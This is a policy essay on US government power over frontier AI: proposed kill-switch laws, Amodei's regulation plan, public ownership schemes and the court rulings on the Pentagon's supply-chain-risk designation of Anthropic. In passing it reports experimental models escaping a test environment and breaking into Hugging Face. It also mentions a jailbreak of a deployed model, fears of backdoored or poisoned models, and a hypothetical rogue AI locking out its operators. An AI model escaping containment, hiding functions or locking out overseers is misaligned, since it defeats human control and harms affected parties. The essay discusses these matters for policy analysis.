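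Even if the government clearly breached the contract, OpenAI's remedies would be slow. Under standard federal contracts, Tillipman explains, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterward. Under an "other transaction" agreement, it has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI has not disclosed which kind of contract it signed. The company says it could terminate the agreement, but termination would come after the misuse and would also withdraw the model from every legitimate user. The government might also refuse to allow it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used its powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

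## Whether the state should have the power to switch AI systems off

Ending a contract is too slow to stop an AI agent that is already breaking into someone's network. Some lawmakers and AI executives therefore want Congress to let the government order operators to restrict a dangerous system, slow it down or stop running it. Opponents expect officials to abuse this power or use it clumsily. Others would go further and have the public own or run the most capable systems.

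### The case for a power to halt

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to slow or shut down a model. OpenAI had just disclosed that some of its experimental models had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu (2026) bases his argument in *AI is already too powerful* on that incident, though he does not think the models meant any harm. He worries that an agent fixed on a goal has no sense of which means are unacceptable. If he sends his son to buy milk with $4 and the price has risen to $5, the boy comes home without milk, whereas an agent might do something comparable to robbing a bank for the extra dollar. He also expects the barriers around such agents to become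 harder to build as models improve.

This explains why someone should be able to stop an agent, but the argument for letting an official order it is different and rests mostly on incentives. A developer that takes down its best model loses revenue, and its customers may move to a rival that has kept quiet about a similar fault. The developer may also notice the problem late. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, lawmakers see the OpenAI incident as evidence that safety planning cannot rely solely on developers' voluntary commitments. Anthropic, which would be subject to such orders, agrees that industry alone should not govern the technology.

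Lieu compares the power to a product recall, such as when the Food and Drug Administration orders contaminated food off the shelves or the highway safety regulator orders a recall of cars with serious defects. The comparison works well for models that customers already use, but less well for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved and had not released them. To stop them, an official would have had to learn about the break-in while it was happening.

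Lieu's most persuasive point may be that the government already halts models without a proper procedure. The Commerce Department's order of June 12, which led Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline, relied on export controls, which were not designed for AI emergencies. Lieu complains that officials had no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He wants them to restrict a system first and shut it down only if nothing less will work.

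The idea has support outside Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed the bill as a commonsense safeguard, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*. Lieu cites polling in which 86% of voters favored making AI companies keep the ability to throttle or shut off their systems. But those voters may not want a cabinet secretary to decide when companies use that ability, which is the more contentious part of his proposal.

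### Amodei's proposal of June 2026

Amodei proposed a different kind of power two days before the Commerce Department's order. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic had wanted little more than transparency from developers about their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains that nobody then knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have required the wrong things. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. If a company commits to a rigid list of requirements, he writes, the ones that matter very little can take 95% of the compliance effort.

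He changed his position because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company says found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. He now wants the government to regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it.

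Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the company's accompanying framework, proposes rules only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The rules would apply only if the developer also earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

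Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The thresholds exempt startups, which answers part of that charge. But a company that already runs such tests would spend less to comply than a rival that has only just crossed the threshold, so the suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere.

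Amodei does not trust officials with an open-ended power either. He would limit it to the four dangers and wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." Anthropic's full framework calls for procedural, judicial and structural safeguards against overly broad discretion. Later in the essay, Amodei worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and he suggests that a legal review panel or the courts could hold an off switch for fully autonomous weapons. A court with that switch could stop the government's own use of a weapon even if nobody in the chain of command is willing to. Most of the debate assumes instead that an official will be stopping a company's product.

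Amodei's power to block deployment would apply before a model is released. It would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had not deployed the models involved. Lieu's emergency order would apply only after something had gone wrong, so it could not keep a model with dangerous abilities off the market before then. Neither power would help much with a copy on a classified network, which the Pentagon would have to switch off itself.

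The case for a halt power depends more on how long misbehaving agents run before someone stops them than on how often agents misbehave. If developers usually stopped a runaway agent within minutes, an official's order would arrive too late to matter, but the case would be much stronger if they took days or refused when asked. So far there is one disputed refusal. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix a flaw in Fable 5 or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic says the flaw was minor.

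### How officials could misuse it

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, objects to how officials acted in June but does not reject the power outright. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) wants Congress to set standards and a process if the federal government is going to switch frontier models on and off. He calls the June action a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts."

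The facts were contested. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Rozenshtein does not decide between the two accounts, but he notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

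The officials may have been acting on a real danger, but an outsider cannot tell. That is a problem even if the danger was real, because other developers may conclude that the company was punished for quarrelling with the administration. They may then keep quiet about a policy they oppose, or give way in a contract negotiation, without the government having to issue an order.

Four trade associations have made this argument in court, though about a different power. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) is advocacy for Anthropic, which is challenging one of the Pentagon's supply chain designations. The associations claim that the Pentagon used national security as a pretext in a contract dispute, skipped the legally required notice and chance to respond, and retaliated against Anthropic for its views. They warn that technology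 companies will question whether selling to the government is worth the risk.

The associations also describe harm to companies that were not part of the dispute. Many of their members had built Claude into products for the government or used it to make them, and had to work out from vague and shifting instructions what to remove. A sudden shutdown would be harder on such companies than an exclusion from contracts, because the model would stop working before they had a replacement. The June order barred access by foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so the company cut off everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that such a control can lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

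Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes the kill switch bill more broadly. He said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that a government switch over any communications technology is "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused." People increasingly use language models to find information and write, so an official who can turn a model off can also interfere with speech. Congress considered an "internet kill switch" for severe emergencies in 2010, but its backers abandoned it, partly over free speech concerns and partly because central control could create a single point of failure. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's criticism of Trump's June memorandum reflects a similar doubt about relying on officials' restraint.

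A state-controlled off switch would be a single point of failure, which is a technical problem as well as a political one. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. To work in that situation, the switch would have to bypass passwords, which would make it very attractive to a foreign intelligence service that wanted to turn off a model American hospitals or military units rely on.

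Thierer also doubts that the power would do much good. He thinks the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use it quickly enough against a cyber intrusion, and he expects companies to aim for the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. He says that in the Hugging Face break-in, the system did what its operators had directed it to do and found security holes along the way. But Lieu never claimed that the models were malicious, and a system that breaks into another company while following instructions still has to be stopped.

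Officials halted Fable 5 without the bill, so defeating it would not take that power away from them. Passing it would not necessarily constrain them either, because an official who could not meet its standards could go back to export controls unless Congress made the new procedure the only lawful way to halt a model. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

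Officials' record of using their discretion is short and not encouraging. In 2026 the administration took two drastic actions against Anthropic, the Pentagon's designations and the Commerce Department's order, while senior officials were publicly attacking the company. Two actions are too few to prove a vendetta, particularly as Anthropic had advertised how dangerous Mythos could be. Critics would have a weaker case if officials halted a politically favored company's model on the same kind of evidence, published their findings and lifted the order once the company had fixed the fault. In August, lawmakers were still attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc," according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

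### Whether a halt power would help China

Thierer's other objection is that new restraints would put American developers at a disadvantage, because American law does not bind Chinese ones. Reason supports this with the example of commercial drones. The United States required years of approvals and paperwork, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market.

The drone example is a fair warning about Amodei's proposal, especially since he models it on the agency that regulates American drones. It is less relevant to Lieu's bill, because an emergency power slows little until someone uses it, whereas a requirement to test every model before release slows every release. Building and maintaining the switch would still cost money.

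An emergency power could still drive customers away from American companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that each expansion of Washington's leverage makes open models more attractive, particularly Chinese ones. A foreign bank that has seen Fable 5 become unavailable may choose a weaker model that it can run on its own computers. The administration seems to have recognized this risk, since Rozenshtein writes that it wanted a quick settlement in June partly because a long ban could weaken confidence in the American AI industry.

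Others argue that safety work and speed don't conflict. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, argue that leadership in AI will take speed as well as breakthroughs in testing, understanding and securing frontier models. Amodei is as worried about China as Thierer is and wants tighter export controls on advanced chips, but he still supports a power to block releases.

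How much the race with China matters depends on the danger officials are trying to stop. If they block a model because criminals could use it to write malware, and a free Chinese model can do the same a few months later, they gain only those months, which may still be worthwhile if defenders use them to repair software. If they stop an agent that is already inside a power company's network, Chinese releases are irrelevant. The objection is therefore much stronger against long bans on whole models than against short halts of particular systems. It would be stronger if emergency halts were frequent or long, and hard to sustain if they lasted only hours.

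### Public ownership and direct control

An order to halt an AI system would leave the company in private hands, but Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wants to give the public a stake in the largest AI companies. He proposes a one-time 50% tax on them, payable in stock to a public fund. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI Companies* reports that the government would also get voting shares and equal representation on each board. Sanders argues that the public should share in the wealth because companies trained their models on humanity's collective books, art, code and conversations. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*, he modeled the fund on Norway's oil fund, now worth $2.3 trillion, and Alaska's, which pays residents $1,000 to $2,000 a year.

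Milder forms of public ownership have some unlikely supporters. Sam Altman told Sanders in a private meeting that he too wants the public to hold equity in AI companies, though not 50%, according to people with knowledge of the conversation cited by Cappelletti and Kim (2026) in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership in AI*. That same week, Trump described a possible "partnership with the American public." In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend public stakes in major companies for what they call civic dividends.

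In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the government should run the two companies if investors give up on them. They expect that the companies may never make a lasting profit, because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and free competitors lag only slightly behind. Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and the computing side would operate like a public water or electric utility.

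Charles Jennings, an AI strategist, bases his case for government control on the danger of the technology, which he considers too powerful for the commercial incentives of a few companies to govern. *What AI nationalization could really look like* describes his 2023 Politico essay, which called for the government to "nationalize key parts of AI" under a commission loosely modeled on the Atomic Energy Commission, the body that controlled much of nuclear power in its early days.

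These schemes would give officials very different powers in an emergency.

| Form of control | Example | What officials would gain | Use in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | The government's 10% of Intel | Part of the profits and a large shareholder's influence | Little |
| Golden share | U.S. Steel | Special powers over the company's operations | Depends on which decisions the deal covers |
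| Half the stock and board seats | Sanders's plan | Votes and the power to block decisions | Directors could press for a halt once they knew of the problem |
| Officials inside a private company | Secure facilities for selected models | Early knowledge of tests and faults | Officials could raise the alarm quickly, but would need legal authority to stop anything |
| Public laboratory and computing utility | Schneier and Sanders's plan | Control of the research, the servers and releases | The agency could switch the system off itself |

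The state can control a company's AI systems without owning part of the company, and buying equity is an indirect way to make those systems safer. A board meets every few weeks or months, which is too seldom to stop an agent that can do its damage in an afternoon. An official who works alongside the company's engineers would learn of a fault much sooner than a director would, even if the government owned no stock.

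Owning equity in AI developers could even make the government slower to switch off their systems. The technology trade association NetChoice argues in *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization* that regulators with a large stake in today's leading developers would want to protect the investment, and would write rules that keep out new competitors. The same incentive would affect a decision to shut down a system. If the government held half of OpenAI, ordering the company's best model offline would cost the public fund billions, and officials would have the same conflict of interest that was supposed to disqualify the developer.

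NetChoice also fears censorship, since officials with a stake in a company could quietly press it to change what its model tells people. It offers no example from an AI company, though the mechanism is plausible. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) attacks the moral premise of Sanders's plan, arguing that influence does not create ownership. That objection matters for who should get the money, but those who want public control for security reasons, like Jennings, do not need to claim that the public wrote the training data.

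A more practical problem with full nationalization is keeping the staff. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard raises the issue of tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. The government could take the weights and the buildings and still be unable to train the next model. Schneier and Sanders would cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and let anyone unhappy with that leave. This might work if the whole industry had collapsed and nobody else was hiring. But if Google and xAI were still paying well, the new national laboratory could lose many of its best people within months.

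A forced takeover could drive away the engineers and slow the work that makes AI companies useful, and China's behavior suggests that this risk is real. The Cairo Review piece observes that Beijing has far more coercive power over its companies than Washington has, yet prefers to steer them through procurement, registration rules and access to computing.

The same piece predicts that the United States will also move gradually. Officials would first demand reports and tests, then set conditions on releases, and then bring developers into classified work and give them priority access to chips and power. They would seriously consider an outright takeover only if those steps failed or a crisis occurred. Possible triggers include a dangerous jump in ability that officials learned about too late, heavy military dependence on a model, and a Chinese breakthrough.

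Schneier and Sanders's own premises weaken the security case for nationalization. If the best models are close to being commodities and free versions follow within months, the government could own OpenAI and Anthropic and still not control the technology. Schneier and Sanders's condition was also far from met in June, when both companies filed to go public amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations.

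A series of incidents that developers failed to stop would strengthen the case for public control, but only if government engineers could do better. There is little sign of that yet, since the Government Accountability Office found uncertainty about monitoring in some Pentagon projects. Public ownership would also do nothing to stop officials from misusing the systems. If the government trained the model, ran the servers and kept the logs, an official who wanted to track protesters would not need a supplier's agreement, and no outside company could refuse to sell the next version.

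## Is a supplier's restriction a security threat? The two Anthropic rulings

In 2026 two federal courts ruled on whether Anthropic became a national security risk by refusing to lift its limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude. A trial judge in California ruled for the company in August. A month later a divided appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon under a different, more broadly worded statute. The second ruling could affect many other companies, because almost every software supplier can restrict or change its product.

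### The orders of February and March 2026

In a Truth Social post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. He wrote that if the company did not help during that period, he would make it comply, "with major civil and criminal consequences to follow."

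Soon afterward, Hegseth posted that, effective immediately, no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this barred a company that sewed Army uniforms from using Claude even in its private business, such as to answer emails from department stores. Hegseth also directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, while requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

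Agencies began to comply the same day, according to a later order by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP." On February 28 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model.

The formal findings came afterward. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, dated his four-page risk memorandum March 2, and Hegseth made two designations on March 3. One relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252, which Congress wrote in 2010 to protect sensitive Pentagon systems from tampering. The other relied on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Section 4713 normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond, but Hegseth found an "urgent national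 security interest" in acting at once, National Law Review reports. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days and to add the ban to current and future contracts.

Michael was still trying to reach a deal. On the morning of March 4, two days after he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, he emailed the company that "we are very close here."

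Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on March 9. It petitioned the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, under the 2018 act, which gives an excluded supplier 60 days to do so (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). It challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation before Judge Lin in California.

On March 26 Lin suspended all three measures before her, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case continued. The D.C. Circuit judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did not decide whether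 Hegseth had acted lawfully, but they agreed to hear the case quickly.

The same three judges heard arguments on May 19. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) describes Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao as doubtful that they could second-guess Hegseth. *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (Whitford, 2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach."

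### Judge Lin's ruling of August 27

Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The government's whole rationale was Michael's memorandum, in which he warned that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party," possibly with hidden backdoors, and that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation if it felt the military had crossed one of its red lines.

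The Pentagon's record did not explain how Anthropic could do this to a copy it cannot reach, and the government's account soon changed. In a court declaration of March 17, Michael said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off. A week later he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. In later briefs, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern." They now feared "model poisoning," meaning that Anthropic might hide a harmful function in a future model. They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black box model, whose inner workings users cannot inspect.

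An insider at any AI company could poison a model, so the Pentagon needed a reason to suspect Anthropic in particular. Its lawyers said it had lost trust in the company because of Anthropic's public statements and its questions about how the military used Claude. The Pentagon had audited the Anthropic software it already had, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found anything malicious.

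Lin held that none of this met the definition in Section 3252, which she read as aimed at covert acts and hacks. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." If a loss of trust were enough, she reasoned, the secretary could designate any supplier he found arrogant or difficult, and the statute would no longer limit him.

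The Pentagon also skipped steps the law requires. The secretary must tell Congress which less drastic measures he considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees discussed none. The Pentagon's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did it instead while he was negotiating with the company.

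Hegseth's ban on private dealings was the easiest part of the case to decide. The government conceded that no statute authorized it and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote.

Lin rejected one of Anthropic's main claims, that Trump's order violated the Constitution's separation of powers. She found that the company had not shown that he clearly lacked authority to issue it. She also wrote that the Pentagon may choose whatever AI supplier it likes.

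### The word "manipulate"

The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on September 25, 2026. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined, and Henderson dissented. The case concerned only the Section 4713 designation, so the result depended on how that statute defines a supply chain risk.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
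| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | A national security system | Covered information technology products |
| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade the system's function, use or operation | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the product's function, use or operation |
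| Ruling on Anthropic | Does not fit the definition | Fits the definition, by two votes to one |

"Adversary" and "subvert" both suggest an enemy, but "any person" plainly does not, so the dispute centered on the meaning of "manipulate." Anthropic argued that the word takes its meaning from "sabotage" and "maliciously" earlier in the list and therefore covers only hostile acts. The majority disagreed. It said that Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that this training manipulates the model's design and operation. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's petition for rehearing quotes the majority as taking "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control."

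Under that definition, the supplier's motive is irrelevant. Katsas wrote that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions," but that whether the statute applies depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He called the manipulation a "certainty" and not just a risk, according to the conservative outlet RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute.

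The majority's approach makes some practical sense. A supplier's good intentions don't help a soldier whose software refuses an order. Refusals are also hard to predict. The Pentagon knew about Anthropic's two contractual limits and could plan around them, but nobody can list in advance every prompt a trained model will refuse.

The text also gives the majority some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and suppliers "extract data" every day without hostile intent. Congress could have copied the 2010 wording into the 2018 act, but it replaced both "adversary" and "subvert." Courts usually assume that such changes are deliberate.

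Henderson's dissent instead applies the principle that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things like the specific items before it. According to National Law Review, she would limit "or otherwise manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts, so Anthropic would not fit the definition. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary mistakenly says she argued the opposite.) She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces contract terms the government dislikes, even if the terms are lawful and the contractor acts in good faith.

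Her reading better explains why the statute separately bans *maliciously* introducing an unwanted function. If every deliberate change to what a product does counted as manipulation, that ban would add nothing, because anyone who introduces such a function has already manipulated the product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

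The majority's account of the facts is also hard to reconcile with Lin's. Lin treated Anthropic's two limits on Pentagon work as purely contractual, while Katsas emphasized restrictions that Anthropic "encodes" into the model. Both can be right, since training makes Claude refuse some requests whatever the contract permits. If so, the restrictions that made Anthropic a risk under the statute may not be the two it refused to give up. The main refusals Lin discusses came from the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic fixed them.

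Even if the Pentagon had won the negotiation and Anthropic had signed an "all lawful uses" clause, the company could still have been a supply chain risk on the majority's reading, because the clause would not have changed Claude's training.

### The same test for ordinary software

National Law Review applies the majority's reading to two common products. A company that rents out software online can usually cut off a customer that stops paying, so it can "deny" the government its use. A developer that can push updates can "manipulate" its application. These examples come from lawyers who advise contractors, not from the court, but they follow easily from the wording. An office printer programmed by its maker to reject other companies' ink seems to fit as well.

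The update example closely resembles the ruling. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, and the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. An update to Claude Gov would be a whole new model, which the Pentagon would test before deciding whether to install it.

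OpenAI fits the majority's definition more closely than Anthropic does, because it runs the filters on its cloud service and could change what its product does while officials are using it. The two companies differed in that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms and Anthropic had not.

A limit might come from what the buyer is entitled to expect. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared losing functions it "deems contractually authorized and necessary." A cutoff for non-payment interferes with nothing the contract authorizes, so it might not be the kind of loss he meant. But the word "deems" leaves that judgment to the Pentagon, and Anthropic's existing policy had never authorized the two disputed uses.

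The statute also requires the secretary to find that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. These requirements could screen out trivial cases. For example, they should block an attempt to designate a payroll company over an unpaid invoice.

In Anthropic's case those requirements did not constrain the Pentagon much. The company argued that ending its contracts would have been enough. The majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to a slow, expensive and uncertain review of every system that used Claude. An official could give the same reason for barring almost any widely used product. Under the narrower statute, by contrast, Lin rejected a bare statement that nothing milder would work. She noted that ordinary procurement rules already let agencies drop a supplier and, once they have formally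 barred it, restrict its work as a subcontractor.

So the definition now covers many suppliers, and their only remaining protection is a judge's willingness to question an official's claim of necessity. A later court could strengthen that protection by reading the necessity requirement strictly, even if "manipulate" keeps its broad meaning.

### Whether the Pentagon was punishing speech

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Both were applying the First Amendment, so the wording of the two statutes cannot explain their disagreement.

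Lin asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, and then whether the government would have done the same without them. Her evidence came mostly from the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and of "corporate virtue-signaling." Michael had written that a manageable business negotiation became an unacceptable threat partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

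Anthropic's history with the Pentagon supported the same conclusion. The company's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

According to National Law Review, the D.C. Circuit majority found no causal link between Anthropic's AI safety advocacy and the Pentagon's removal of Claude. It concluded that the Pentagon removed Claude because Anthropic would not accept the "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without retaliation, and the Pentagon had kept negotiating even after the company published articles calling for limits.

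The majority's best argument is the order of events. On February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth threatened to make the designation unless Anthropic accepted the contract term. He did not ask the company to stop talking. Lin answered that newspapers had already been covering the dispute for weeks. She also pointed to a filing in which the government said the risk of secret changes would exist "regardless of DoW's contractual rights." If so, agreeing to the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the danger, and the contract dispute cannot fully explain the designation.

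The contract dispute explains why the Pentagon dropped Claude, but not why a housing finance regulator had to drop it too, or why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using it in unrelated work. Those broader measures were before Lin but not the D.C. Circuit, which may explain part of the disagreement, though not all of it, because Michael gave Anthropic's hostility in the press as a reason in the risk assessment itself.

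At a hearing before Lin, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. Lin wrote that the law on this question is already settled.

The courts also split on fair notice. Lin applied a rule that the government must usually hear a company before it both damages the company's reputation and takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for contracts. She saw no emergency, and a hearing would have let Anthropic correct the mistake about backdoor access. The majority held that the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly and could hear Anthropic afterward.

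The Pentagon later reviewed the designation and reaffirmed it on June 3, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026). Anthropic filed a second petition, which the court joined to the first. The majority called any procedural failings harmless because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. The June result supports that prediction, but it is an awkward reason to excuse a missing hearing, since it gives officials less obligation to listen when they have firmly made up their minds.

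The two courts also weighed Anthropic's success differently. The majority doubted that the designation had done special harm to Anthropic's reputation, noting reports that its valuation had passed $900 billion. Lin gave little weight to its growth since March because her injunction had been protecting the company.

### What remains in force

| Measure | Position after the two rulings |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | Lin found retaliation and a denial of due process, and granted relief against the agencies that carried it out |
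| Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic | Unlawful; the government did not defend its legal basis |
| Section 3252 designation | Lin set it aside |
| Section 4713 designation | In force |
| Removal of Claude from Pentagon systems and contract work | May continue under Section 4713 |

Civilian agencies may therefore buy from Anthropic, though they are not required to. Lin's order does not require the Pentagon to resume using Claude, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar the company government-wide. A contractor may use Claude for its private customers but not for its Pentagon work.

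That line is hard to draw inside a company. The standard contract clause forbids using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract." National Law Review asks whether the ban covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports the contract, or another company's software that has Claude built in and that the whole staff uses. Some contractors have received differently worded requests to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products. The safest response may be to remove Claude everywhere, which is roughly what Hegseth demanded in his unlawful post.

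Anthropic told Lin that reinstating all the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It has not said publicly how much of that would come from the Section 4713 designation alone. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's claim that the Pentagon's blacklisting has already cost it billions in lost business.

### The request for a rehearing

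On October 13 Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor." It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the statute's notice protections, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's decisions on due process, and that the judges overlooked plain evidence of retaliation.

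A recent case supports Anthropic's due process argument. On August 18, the D.C. Circuit itself decided in *Hesai* that the Pentagon should have given a Chinese company notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a "Chinese military company." Lin relied on that decision and saw no principled reason to treat the Section 3252 designation differently. The government can reply that Hegseth made an express finding of urgency under Section 4713.

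On October 20, seventeen former national security officials filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They include Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, former national security advisers. The officials wrote that the decision "came first, with rationales supplied after the fact," according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also expect AI companies to drop safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. OpenAI's agreement suggests that a company may instead keep its safeguards and accept the Pentagon's wording.

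On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is difficult to accept because the majority's reading of "manipulate" would apply to any supplier of covered technology.

The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but not how often it denies petitions for rehearing. A rehearing would not by itself lift the designation, because the court declined in April to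 suspend it during the litigation.

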